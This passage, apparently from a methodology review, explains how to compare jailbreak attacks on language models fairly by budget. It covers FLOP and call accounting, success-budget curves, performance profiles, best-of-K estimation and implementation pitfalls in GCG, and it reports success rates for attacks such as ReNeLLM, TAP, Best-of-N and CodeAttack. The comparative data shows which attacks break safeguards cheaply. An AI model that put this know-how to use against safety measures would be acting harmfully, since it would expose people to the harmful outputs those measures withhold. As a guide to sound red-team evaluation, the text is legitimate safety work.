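| PAIR | 17.5 | 49.5 |
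| GCG | 186.9 | 218.9 |

Without the judge, a GCG step takes about 53 times as much compute as a template step. With the judge, the ratio is only about 6, because one judge call takes 32 TFLOPs, nine times as many as generating the response it assesses. The formula also leaves out the compute used to read the input. Reading a 500-token template would add 7 TFLOPs to the template step, tripling its total without the judge.

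A reasonable rule is to count a judge call as part of an attack's resource use if the verdict affects what the attack does next, including when it stops, and to record the other judge calls as part of running the experiment. Boreiko and colleagues similarly count a judge when it is part of the attack. This rule would count the judge calls of a template attack that stops at the first accepted response, but not those used to evaluate standard GCG, whose search never uses a verdict.

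The totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with their formulas. They put the judge's average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would require 29 to 35 TFLOPs per verdict. Every request needs at least one verdict, but their smallest total on HarmBench, for a template attack on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, is 8.2 TFLOPs, enough for the judge to process only about 500 tokens. They say in an appendix that they cut the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before judging, so the real inputs may have been that short, but they don't say which length they used to calculate the totals.

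The GCG totals are also puzzling. The average compute needed to reach a 50% success rate on one 8-billion-parameter model is 59.3 TFLOPs, but the formula gives about 210 TFLOPs for the search in a single step. The procedure tries the plain request first, so requests that succeeded immediately may have lowered the average, although the formula as written counts a full step for them. Quoting the totals, or ratios between attacks based on them, would be unwise until these points are resolved.

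The judge's compute may also distort comparisons between targets. As the target grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much better against GCG than against templates. But part of the contrast arises because each GCG step takes about 14 times as much compute on a model 14 times as big, while much of a template step's compute goes to the judge, which stays the same size. Beyer and colleagues correct for the target's size by dividing FLOPs by its parameter count when they compare models.

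### Comparing two costs at once

If target calls and attacker calls both matter and nobody knows their relative price, a tester can still rule out some attacks. One attack Pareto-dominates another if it needs no more of either resource and less of at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates make up the Pareto frontier. He and colleagues applied this test to seven attacks that use an attacker model, asking what each needed to reach a given success rate. For 60% of the JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

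| Attack | Target-call budget | Average attacker calls | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | Yes |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.48 | Yes |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | Yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.22 | No |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.61 | No |

PAIR, for example, dominates AutoDAN-Turbo because it needs fewer target calls and fewer attacker calls. (The seventh attack, AutoDAN, never reached 60%.) ReNeLLM needs only one target call because it may rewrite the request many times before sending anything. At 90% success, ReNeLLM needed 4 target calls and about 30 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming, which builds an archive of varied inputs, needed 82 target calls and 20 attacker calls. He and colleagues conclude that no attack driven by an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate.

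The frontier doesn't reveal which attack to choose, but a rough exchange rate does. If an attacker call costs less than one target call, ReNeLLM is the cheapest attack in the table. Rainbow Teaming is cheapest if the ratio is between about 1 and 6, and PAIR is cheapest above that. TAP is never the cheapest at any ratio, even though it is on the frontier, because it saves less than one attacker call compared with ReNeLLM and needs seven more target calls. (The calculation is approximate because the target figures are limits and the attacker figures are averages.)

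Some of the trade-offs are also very small. In a second experiment, with a larger Llama model, HarmBench requests and a different attacker model, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. PAIR stays on the frontier only because it used 0.04 fewer attacker calls, a difference that could easily disappear if someone repeated the experiment. For practical purposes, ReNeLLM was best on both measures in that test.

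Neither measure includes calls to other auxiliary models. ReNeLLM uses a separate filter to check each rewritten request and tries again if the request no longer looks harmful, up to ten times. He and colleagues leave these checks and the judge's verdicts out of the attacker calls. Including them would raise ReNeLLM's call count and might change the frontier.

He and colleagues also used their results to design a new attack, ReCode, which makes exactly one attacker call for each target call. With a budget of 20 target calls, ReCode succeeded on 81% of requests across five models and made 7 attacker calls per request on average, compared with 57% and 18.7 calls for ReNeLLM. This is a large improvement on the two measures ReCode was designed for, but neither measure includes the work of developing ReCode's prewritten templates.

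### Batched, blocked and abandoned calls

When a target model generates several responses to the same input in a batch, it reads the input only once, although each response counts as a target call. Beyer and colleagues estimate that, for GCG, reading the input takes 3.2 TFLOPs and writing each response takes 3.8. Fifty responses to the same input therefore take about 193 TFLOPs, while one response to each of 50 different inputs takes 350. A tester who reports FLOPs should specify whether the total accounts for this reuse, known as caching.

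Blocked calls should count as well. When He and colleagues ran ReCode against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the interface marked 40.4% of its 1,580 calls as filtered. They counted all of them; without the filtered calls, the total would have been about 940. A filtered input may use little or none of the target's computation, but the provider still receives it and has an obvious reason to look at the account. He and colleagues also count refusals and unsuccessful generations. It seems fair to leave out a call that failed on the tester's own side, such as when a lost network connection kept the input from reaching the provider, as long as the log records the failure.

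Attacks that stop at the first success can use less than their full budget. The average amount used is then useful, but only if it includes the failures. Suppose an attack has a budget of 100 calls per request, succeeds on 10 of 100 requests after five calls each, and uses its whole budget on the other 90. Its successful runs average five calls, but it made 9,050 calls in total, or 905 for every success.

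He and colleagues include failures by counting each one as if it had used the full budget. They don't report an average for template sets, which run out early. Counting the calls each attack made would cover both cases. An attack that fails after trying eight templates would count as eight calls, regardless of its budget.

### Costs shared between requests

Some expenses don't belong to any single request. An attack may train an attacker model, practise on the target, or optimise one string that it then uses everywhere. If the shared cost is F, the additional cost per request is v, and the attack faces n requests, the average cost per request is

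F/n + v.

Suppose one attack makes 5,000 target calls during training and then 5 per request, while another needs no training but makes 30 per request.

| Average target calls per request | 10 requests | 100 requests | 200 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack | 505 | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| Untrained attack | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The trained attack costs about 17 times as much as the untrained one over 10 requests and a third as much over 1,000. Their costs are equal at 200 requests, the number of standard requests in HarmBench. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, the untrained attack would look less costly only because that test set is smaller. Papers should therefore report F and v separately, so that readers can calculate the cost for their own n.

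The right n is the number of requests that someone would realistically attack before the training became obsolete, which could be quite small. A short life raises the cost per request, because the total is divided among fewer requests. Boreiko and colleagues instead use it to defend leaving ready-made templates and strings out of the count, since they expect developers to patch these in newer models.

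Warm-up calls to the target are part of F. He et al. count the responses that AutoDAN-Turbo generates during its warm-up towards its target-call budget, so it gets no uncounted practice on the target. If one warm-up serves the whole test set, it doesn't fit sensibly under a cap of 20 calls per request, and the tester should list it separately.

The two main units, FLOPs and target calls, diverge again when an attack uses a surrogate, meaning an open model on which it prepares inputs for a different target. All of the surrogate's computation counts towards the FLOPs total, but it adds no target calls. It belongs in v if the attack prepares a new string for each request, and in F if one string serves them all. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on one with 8 billion. The strings succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of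 JailbreakBench requests. With 100 tokens of optimised text, their formula gives about 13 TFLOPs for the search in each step on the small model, compared with 210 on the large one.

A few recent attacks, such as those mentioned by He and colleagues, have no separate training phase and instead keep a collection of skills that grows from one request to the next. The number of target calls a request takes then depends on its place in the queue. If an attack spends 60 target calls on each of the first ten requests and 5 on each one after that, its average is 60 over 10 requests, 10.5 over 100 and about 5.6 over 1,000. It is better to run all the attacks through the same sequence of requests, plot the total calls and successes after each one, and repeat the run in a different random order. Clearing an attack's memory before every request would test a weaker attack than the one its developers built.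 If an attack starts with memory built up in its developers' earlier experiments, the calls used to build it belong in F.

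## Comparing success across a range of budgets

After choosing a unit for the budget, the tester has to decide how much each attack may use. ASR@B measures success at only one budget, and the attacks may rank differently at another. It is therefore better to calculate ASR@B at every budget up to the largest one tested and plot the results as a success-budget curve.

Drawing the curve doesn't require any extra target calls. The tester runs the attack on each request up to the largest budget and records tᵢ, the number of the call that produced the first success on request i. If the attack never succeeds, tᵢ is infinite. For any smaller budget b,

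ASR@b = (number of requests with tᵢ ≤ b) / n.

Suppose an attack succeeds on four of five requests, at calls 1, 3, 3 and 20. Its curve starts at 20% at one call, rises to 60% at three calls and reaches 80% at 20 calls. A curve never falls, because a larger budget doesn't undo an earlier success.

### How rankings changed with the budget

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks in this way: three template sets, Best-of-N and seven attacks that use an attacker model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. Each attack could make up to 100 target calls per request, and Llama Guard 4 judged all the responses. He and colleagues first gave the seven attacks the same attacker model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and later repeated the tests with a Mistral model of the same size.

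On the HarmBench requests, TAP beat Best-of-N against the smaller Llama model by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 calls. Two papers could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree about which attack was stronger, if one reported only the five-call budget and the other only the 100-call budget.

The averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench show several more changes of order:

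| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM came first at every budget, so any of them would have been enough to identify the winner. The order below it varied much more with the budget. Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR was last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. The set-up may explain part of its decline. He and colleagues ran PAIR as a single conversation of up to 100 rounds, whereas its developers ran 30 conversations of at most three rounds, which gives the attack many fresh starts.

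Averages also hide differences between targets. After 100 calls against GPT-4o, Best-of-N had succeeded on 54.5% of the HarmBench requests and TAP on 85.0%, so the lead that Best-of-N gained on the small Llama model didn't carry over.

Simple attacks did surprisingly well. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that present the request as a programming task, succeeded on 90.7% of HarmBench requests on average with at most eight calls per request. Only ReNeLLM did better, with a budget of 100 calls. Against the smaller Llama model, a single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call each, a rate that neither PAIR nor Best-of-N reached within ten calls. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% and beat six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model. The comparison somewhat favors CodeAttack, because it doesn't count the searching its developers did beforehand.

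Rainbow Teaming succeeded on none of the 200 HarmBench requests against the larger gpt-oss model but on 47 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The two sets of requests are probably too similar to explain this gap, so something may have gone wrong in the HarmBench run. Small leads in the study are weak evidence, since He and colleagues found overlapping confidence intervals for some attacks at some budgets.

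### Fixing the budget or fixing the success rate

There are two standard ways to compare optimisation algorithms. A fixed-budget comparison gives each algorithm the same number of steps and measures how good its solution is. A fixed-target comparison sets the required quality and measures how many steps each algorithm takes to reach it. On a success-budget curve, the first means reading up from a budget to a success rate, and the second means reading across from a success rate to a budget.

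Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe in *COCO* how a platform for testing numerical optimisers measures performance. They prefer to fix a target and compare how quickly each optimiser reaches it. They argue that "A is seven times faster than B" has a clear meaning, whereas halving the value of the function being minimised may be trivial on one problem and extremely difficult on another. This objection to fixed budgets has less force for jailbreaks, because a success rate is a share of requests, and a difference between two shares is easy to interpret.

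Comparing attacks at a fixed success rate is still useful, particularly at high success rates, where a few more percentage points can require many calls. The previous section did this at 60% success, where TAP needed slightly fewer target calls than Rainbow Teaming. TAP also needed fewer at 30% (2 calls against 3), but it needed more at 90% (89 against 82). PAIR never reached 90%, which shows only that it would have needed more than 100 calls.

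When an attack hasn't reached the target success rate by the end of the experiment, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the budget it needs as infinite. For example, they record an infinite budget for GCG to reach 50% success against one version of the open model Tulu 3, although GCG had reached 31% when the experiment stopped after ten steps. Recording the budget as "more than ten steps" would describe the evidence better.

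Which comparison to use depends on the attacker's situation. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 1998) distinguishes three situations. If there is no time limit, the average running time may be enough. If there is a hard limit, only the probability of finishing within it matters. For an attacker who expects to lose the account after 20 calls, that probability is ASR@20. In the most general case, a solution loses value over time, and the evaluator needs the whole curve of success rate against budget.

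### Run-time distributions

The curve has a close relative in the work of Hoos and Stützle. They studied Las Vegas algorithms, which take a random amount of time but never return a wrong answer. If RT is the running time on a particular problem, the run-time distribution is

rtd(t) = P(RT ≤ t),

the probability that the algorithm has found a solution by time t. To estimate it, a researcher runs the algorithm many times on that problem with a very high time limit and calculates the share of runs that have succeeded by each t.

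In one of their examples, two algorithms tackle the same problem and their curves cross at about 120 steps. The first is ahead until then but levels off at a success probability of about 9%, while the second keeps improving, so the winner depends on the time limit. However, if the first algorithm restarts about every 57 steps, it becomes about 24% faster than the second. An attack whose curve flattens early might also benefit from restarts, provided that it makes random choices, but a fixed template set at temperature zero would gain nothing from them.

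Hoos and Stützle also show how little we can learn from an average running time. Suppose an algorithm's running time has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds. If we know only the mean, we must allow 10,000 seconds to guarantee a 99% chance of success. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds, and knowing that the distribution is exponential, as it often was in their experiments, reduces it to 460.

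A run-time distribution describes many runs on one problem, whereas a success-budget curve usually describes one run on each of many requests. The two can have very different shapes. Hoos and Stützle studied an algorithm on 100 logical formulas. Restarting it didn't help on any individual formula, because its chance of success in the next step didn't depend on how long it had been running. But when they averaged the 100 run-time distributions, the curve flattened because the easy formulas were solved first, which wrongly suggested that the algorithm should restart after about 750 steps.

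The same thing happens with jailbreaks. Suppose that each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of the requests and a 1% chance on the rest. The curve climbs to about 50% within five calls and then rises very slowly, because most of the remaining requests are hard ones. The tenth attempt on any given request is still as likely to succeed as the first. The curve would also flatten if the attack's later attempts were less likely to succeed than its earlier ones. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester has to run the attack repeatedly on the same requests.

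The assumption that a returned answer is always correct also fails for jailbreaks. *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms*, a draft book chapter, uses the term "Monte Carlo algorithm" for a randomised algorithm that sometimes returns wrong answers. An attack with a fallible judge fits this definition. Judging errors accumulate as the number of attempts grows, so they may account for part of the rise in the attack's curve.

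### Data profiles and performance profiles

Researchers who test optimisers on many problems mostly use two kinds of plot, and *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts both among the most widely adopted tools. One of them, the data profile, is essentially a success-budget curve. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it for problems in which each evaluation of the function is expensive, such as a long simulation. If solver s needs t(p,s) evaluations to solve problem p, and p has m(p) variables, the data profile is

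d_s(α) = share of problems with t(p,s) / (m(p) + 1) ≤ α.

Moré and Wild divide by m(p) + 1 because problems with more variables generally take more evaluations. They say this scaling is only illustrative, and harmful requests have no obvious equivalent of the number of variables. Without the scaling, d_s(α) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within α calls, or ASR@α.

Data profiles may suit jailbreaks better than they suit optimisation. Moré and Wild count a problem as solved when a solver comes close enough to the best value found by any tested solver, so adding a better solver can make the others look worse. Adding a better attack does not have this effect, because a judge applies the same criterion to an attack's responses regardless of which other attacks are in the study.

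A performance profile measures each solver against the fastest one. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), wanted to avoid averages, which a few very hard problems can dominate and which require some arbitrary treatment of failures. They divide each solver's cost by the lowest cost that any solver achieved on that problem,

r(p,s) = t(p,s) / (lowest t(p,·) among all solvers),

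and plot

ρ_s(τ) = share of problems with r(p,s) ≤ τ.

The value at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was the fastest or tied for fastest. At very large τ, the curve levels off at the share of problems the solver can solve, since a failure never counts as within any multiple of the best time. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of performance profiles.

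The two plots can rank attacks differently. In a variation on an example by Moré and Wild, one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests after 10 calls each, and another succeeds on the other 60 after 50 calls each. The performance profile puts the second attack ahead, 60% to 40%, at every value of τ, because each attack is the fastest on every request it succeeds on. The data profile shows that someone with a budget of 30 calls per request should choose the first attack, since the second would not succeed on any request.

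Performance profiles need more care when there are more than two competitors. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, give this example, in which lower numbers are better:

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

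C is within a factor of two of the best solver on 60% of the problems and B on only 40%, so C appears better than B. Without A, B is within a factor of two on all five problems and C still on 60%, because each is now compared with the better of B and C. Gould and Scott saw the same reversal in a real study of 207 problems. Their remedy is to draw a series of profiles, removing the leading solver each time.

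New jailbreak attacks appear constantly, and adding one to a performance profile could reorder the rest. Performance profiles also rely on ratios, which can exaggerate differences between small numbers. An attack that succeeds on its second call uses twice as many calls as one that succeeds on its first, but the difference may be pure luck and few attackers would care about it. The success-budget curve should therefore be the main plot, with a performance profile as a useful supplement to show how often each attack needed the smallest budget.

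### Cost per success

One simple measure of efficiency is the total number of calls, including those made on failed requests, divided by the number of successes. In He and colleagues' HarmBench results against the smaller Llama model, TAP averaged 16.2 calls per request and succeeded on 91.5% of requests, so it used 16.2 / 0.915 ≈ 17.7 calls per success. For Best-of-N, the figure is 27.4 / 0.96 ≈ 28.5. TAP used fewer calls per success, although Best-of-N succeeded more often.

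| | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 200 requests | 183 | 192 |
| Total target calls | 3,240 | 5,480 |
| Calls spent on failed requests | 1,700 | 800 |
| Calls per success | 17.7 | 28.5 |
| Calls per success, ignoring failures | 8.4 | 24.4 |

Best-of-N's nine additional successes took 2,240 additional calls, or about 249 each. Whether it is the better attack at this budget depends on whether another success is worth about 249 calls.

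Hansen and colleagues use the same calculation to estimate expected running time. If p is the probability that a run succeeds,

expected running time = (average cost of a successful run) + ((1 − p) / p) × (average cost of a failed run).

The second term is there because a person who restarts after every failure can expect (1 − p) / p failed runs before the first success. For TAP, the formula gives 8.4 + (0.085 / 0.915) × 100 ≈ 17.7, as before.

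More than half of TAP's calls went to the 17 requests on which it failed, and those runs ended at 100 calls only because He and colleagues capped them there. If the cap had been 1,000 calls and every failed run had still failed, TAP's average calls per success would have risen to about 101 and Best-of-N's to about 66, reversing their order without changing either success rate. If all the failed runs had succeeded at call 150, the averages would have been about 20 for TAP and 29 for Best-of-N. The average therefore means little unless the cap is reported with it.

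The problem gets worse as the success rate falls. Against the larger gpt-oss model, TAP succeeded on 22.5% of requests and needed about 381 calls per success, but about 90% of its calls came from failed runs. Hansen and colleagues warn that the estimate is likely to be too pessimistic when a benchmark imposes the cap and fewer than half of the runs succeed.

The restart interpretation also assumes that every run is on essentially the same problem. This is roughly true on the COCO platform, where the runs use about 15 variants of one mathematical function, but harmful requests differ much more. A person who wants an answer to one particular request can't expect to get it after 17.7 calls, because that request might take two calls or be one of the 17 on which TAP failed. The figure is more useful to a developer who needs many successful attacks, perhaps to train a defence, and doesn't mind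 which requests they come from.

Readers can check whether a published average number of calls is consistent with the reported success rate. If every failure counts as 100 calls and every success takes at least one, an attack with a success rate of p must average at least 100(1 − p) + p calls. For TAP against GPT-4o with the Mistral attacker model, He and colleagues report 71% success and an average of 18.1 calls, but the minimum at that success rate is 29.7. A few other averages in their appendix are also too low, though the HarmBench figures used above meet the minimum.

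### Estimating best-of-K success

When the attempts on a request are independent, as they are in Best-of-N, their order carries no information. The tester can then draw n responses per request, with n larger than K, and use all of them to estimate best-of-K success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a formula that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for evaluating programs written by language models. If c of the n responses are successes, the estimate for that request is

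1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of K responses that contain no success. With ten responses, two of them successful, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 56 of these miss both successes. The estimated best-of-5 rate is therefore 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. The tester calculates this for each request and averages the results.

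The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment. A simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average. It puts the observed success rate, 2/10, into the earlier formula for repeated attempts, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. The bias is easiest to see for a request with no successes in the sample, because the simpler method then gives a 0% chance of success for any number of attempts.

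Some testers make a different mistake, with the opposite effect, by averaging the one-shot success rate over all requests and then applying the formula to the average. In the example where half of the requests have a 50% chance of success per attempt and half have a 1% chance, the average chance is 25.5%, and 1 − 0.745¹⁰ gives a success rate of about 95% after ten attempts. The correct figure is the average of 1 − 0.5¹⁰ and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, which is only 55%. The first estimate is too high because most of the additional attempts on easy requests are wasted and can't be used on the hard ones instead.

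The unbiased formula doesn't work for PAIR, TAP or any other attack that learns from earlier responses. PAIR's fifth input depends on the first four, so a random group of five inputs from a long run isn't what PAIR would have produced with a budget of five. For these attacks, the tester has to keep the calls in order, and getting a more precise curve requires repeating whole runs.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

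The formula requires at least K responses per request, which takes a lot of compute when K is 1,000 or 10,000. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict success at such budgets from a smaller sample. SABER assumes that attempts on the same request are independent and have the same probability of success, and that this probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, determine its shape between 0 and 1. It fits α and β to the number of successes on each request.

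For large N, the assumptions imply that the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If the tester has measured ASR@n, the prediction for a larger budget is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. Since 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5, each tenfold increase in the budget halves the share that remains unbroken. The predicted success rate is 90% at 1,000 attempts and 95% at 10,000. A smaller α means slower progress, because more requests have a chance of success close to zero. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the equations are clear.)

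Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The shortcut based on each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points and never overestimated. SABER's largest error was predicting 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. It could also estimate the budget needed for a given success rate. In one case it predicted that an attack would need 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the attack needed 484.

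The ranking also changed in tests against GPT-4.1 mini. The random text alterations used in Best-of-N started behind ADV-LLM, which trains a model to write additions to the request. The alterations were ahead by the 15th attempt, and at 1,000 attempts they had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. A tester who can run only a few attempts might use SABER to estimate whether the ranking is likely to change at larger budgets.

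These results are encouraging for a tenfold extrapolation, but the assumptions become riskier for larger ones. Feng and colleagues checked that the Beta distribution fitted their data, but a good fit to a small sample is little evidence about requests whose chance of success is one in a million. The model also implies that success eventually approaches 100%. If 10% of requests are impossible for an attack, its success rate will level off at 90%, and a small sample can't distinguish these requests from very difficult ones. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related fit in which no problem's chance of success exceeds an estimated ceiling. This lets the model fit the easy problems more flexibly, but predictions for large budgets depend mainly on the hardest ones.

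SABER assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to many attacks. An attack that learns from its failures may improve faster than SABER predicts, and one that uses a fixed set of templates will stop improving once it has tried them all. Even for a suitable attack, the fitted parameters apply only to the combination of attack, target, judge and request set used to fit them.

### Where to stop

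A low cap on steps favours attacks that make progress quickly. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave GCG, PAIR and a template attack ten steps each. That was enough for the template attack to try most or all of its eight templates. GCG, which normally examines 256,000 candidates over 500 steps, examined only 1,280.

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against computation instead of steps, which corrects part of the imbalance, since each GCG step takes far more computation than a template step. But the two curves then overlap only at small budgets. In the worked example from the previous section, ten template steps take 355 TFLOPs with the judge included, while two GCG steps take 438, so the template curve ends before GCG finishes its second step. The experiment can show that templates reach a moderate success rate with less computation, but not which attack would be stronger if both had the computation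 of a full GCG run.

Because of such problems, some researchers prefer to run every attack with its developers' settings. An attack's parts are designed to work together, and cutting the search short may mean testing a version that nobody would use. This approach has a precedent in optimisation, where Dolan and Moré left nearly all parameters at the solvers' defaults, raised the iteration limits as far as each program allowed, and stopped a run only after an hour. None of the failures they recorded came from hitting an iteration limit.

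But the developers' settings include a budget. If one attack makes 90 calls by default and another makes 10,000, comparing their final success rates again means comparing attacks with unequal budgets. Dolan and Moré avoided this problem by giving every solver the same time limit and recording how long each one took. A jailbreak tester can similarly keep the developers' settings for everything except the length of the search, run each attack for at least as long as its developers intended, and compare the curves at the budgets they share. If running an attack for that long is too expensive, the paper should report the cap as a fraction of the attack's usual search length.

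The plot should also distinguish attacks that finished from attacks that the tester stopped. A set of eight deterministic templates has nothing left to try after eight calls, so its curve can continue as a flat line. If the tester stops Best-of-N at 100 calls, its curve should end there, because nobody knows what its success rate would have been with more calls.

Estimating success at small budgets from one long run works well for Best-of-N, which does the same thing at every budget. It can be unfair to attacks whose design depends on the total budget. PAIR's original design, for example, runs 30 parallel conversations of three rounds each. If the log lists all the first-round calls before any second-round ones, ASR@30 covers 30 opening attempts and no revisions. If it lists one conversation after another, ASR@30 covers ten complete conversations. The order doesn't affect the final success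 rate, but it may change the rates at smaller budgets. The tester should choose the order before the experiment and, if a small budget is important, run the attack again with settings suited to that budget.

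## Implementing and tuning the competing attacks, and choosing baselines

A success-budget curve describes the tester's implementation of an attack, which may differ from the published attack. Even careful implementations of the same attack can give quite different success rates.

Beyer and colleagues measured this for GCG. They ran it for 250 steps on each of the first 100 HarmBench requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, and counted a request as a success if the string from any step worked. They then repeated the experiment with several set-ups that a competent researcher might choose:

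| Chat template | Token filter | Numeric precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | Standard GCG software | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation to mark where each turn begins and ends. Meta, which developed Llama, recommends one version, and the Hugging Face library supplies another. The token filter discards strings that a user couldn't send. Storing the model's weights with 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory but makes them less precise. The system message contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's input.

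The set-ups with a system message differed only in implementation, yet their success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. That 14-point range is wider than the gap between some competing algorithms. In He and colleagues' averages on JailbreakBench, Best-of-N, Rainbow Teaming and TAP were within 7 points of each other after 100 calls.

Some of the individual effects are less certain. Beyer and colleagues describe the 8-bit model's success rate as 14 points lower, but they compare it with the top row, which also has a different template. Compared with the row that differs only in precision, the drop is 6 points, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. The drop to 47% without a system message is much too large to be chance.

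### Errors that give no warning

Beyer and colleagues also studied an implementation mistake. Llama 2 begins each response with an invisible token that represents a space. GCG tries to make the model start with a particular phrase, and if the programmer omits the space from that phrase, the search has to overcome the model's strong tendency to produce the space first. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests with the space and 63% without it. The program runs normally either way, and the space disappears when the software converts tokens back into text, so reading the responses doesn't reveal the mistake. A researcher who made this mistake only in the GCG baseline would give a new attack a 28-point advantage.

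*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox from the same research group, corrects this and several other errors. Its developers report that the corrections raised GCG's success rate against Llama 2 by up to 28%. That increase is probably much the same effect, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Another correction makes attacks slightly weaker. GCG edits tokens directly, whereas a chat user sends text that the service then divides into tokens. Some token sequences can't result from any text, because the service would merge neighbouring fragments. Older programs checked the attack string alone, so they missed merges where it meets the rest of the conversation. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs, this ruled out about 2% more candidates and affected 94% of the runs. Without this check, an attack may get credit for inputs that nobody could type.

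Processing several inputs together, known as batching, can also change the target's responses. With random sampling switched off, Llama 3.1 8B should give the same response to an input whether or not the software batches it with others. Only 19% of the batched responses matched the unbatched ones with the standard software, compared with 71% with the toolbox's own code. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues found that a Llama model set to choose the most likely word every time still occasionally gave different responses to the same request.

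### What to hold constant

Everything that belongs to the target or to the scoring should be identical for all the attacks:

- the exact version of the target model, its numeric precision, and the software and batch size used to run it;
- the chat template and system message, including any date that the template inserts automatically;
- the temperature, other sampling settings and maximum response length;
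- the rule for which inputs an ordinary user could send;
- the requests, the judge, and the rules for counting calls and stopping.

Some attacks work by changing one of these. Generation Exploitation, for example, varies the sampling settings. The tester can give every attack the same freedom or report such an attack separately, since it requires a more powerful attacker. Letting only one attack change the temperature, without disclosing it, would make the comparison unfair.

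The attacker model is a harder case, because it is arguably part of the attack. He and colleagues used the same open model for all seven attacks that need an attacker model, so that a stronger model wouldn't look like a better search method. An open model also avoids the risk that a commercial provider's safety filter will block the attacker model. Using one shared model is the right choice for comparing search methods, but someone choosing a complete attack would rather see each one tested with the attacker model it would use in practice, with that model's cost included. Repeating the test with a second attacker model, as He and colleagues did, helps show whether the ranking depends on the model used.

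Saving the exact tokens that reach the target at every step, as *AdversariaLLM* does, also lets anyone check the log for differences between the templates two attacks used.

### Rebuilding published attacks

Even in a common set-up, a reimplemented attack may differ from the original. One way to check is to run it under the original paper's conditions and see whether it achieves the published success rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* did this for 30 attacks, using language models to write the code. One model turned the paper into a plan, a second wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan and requested corrections. For 22 of the attacks, the models could also consult the original code. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

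The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This sounds almost perfect, but an attack that is 20 points too strong and one that is 20 points too weak also have an average error of zero. The individual results are much more varied:

| Measure | Rebuilt rate minus published rate |
|---|---|
| Mean | +0.26 points |
| Mean size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 5.7 points |
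| Largest shortfall | −16.0 points |
| Largest excess | +20.0 points |
| Attacks more than 10 points off | 6 of 30 |

(Three of the gaps printed in the paper don't match the success rates beside them. Recalculating them gives the same mean but an average size of 5.9 points.)

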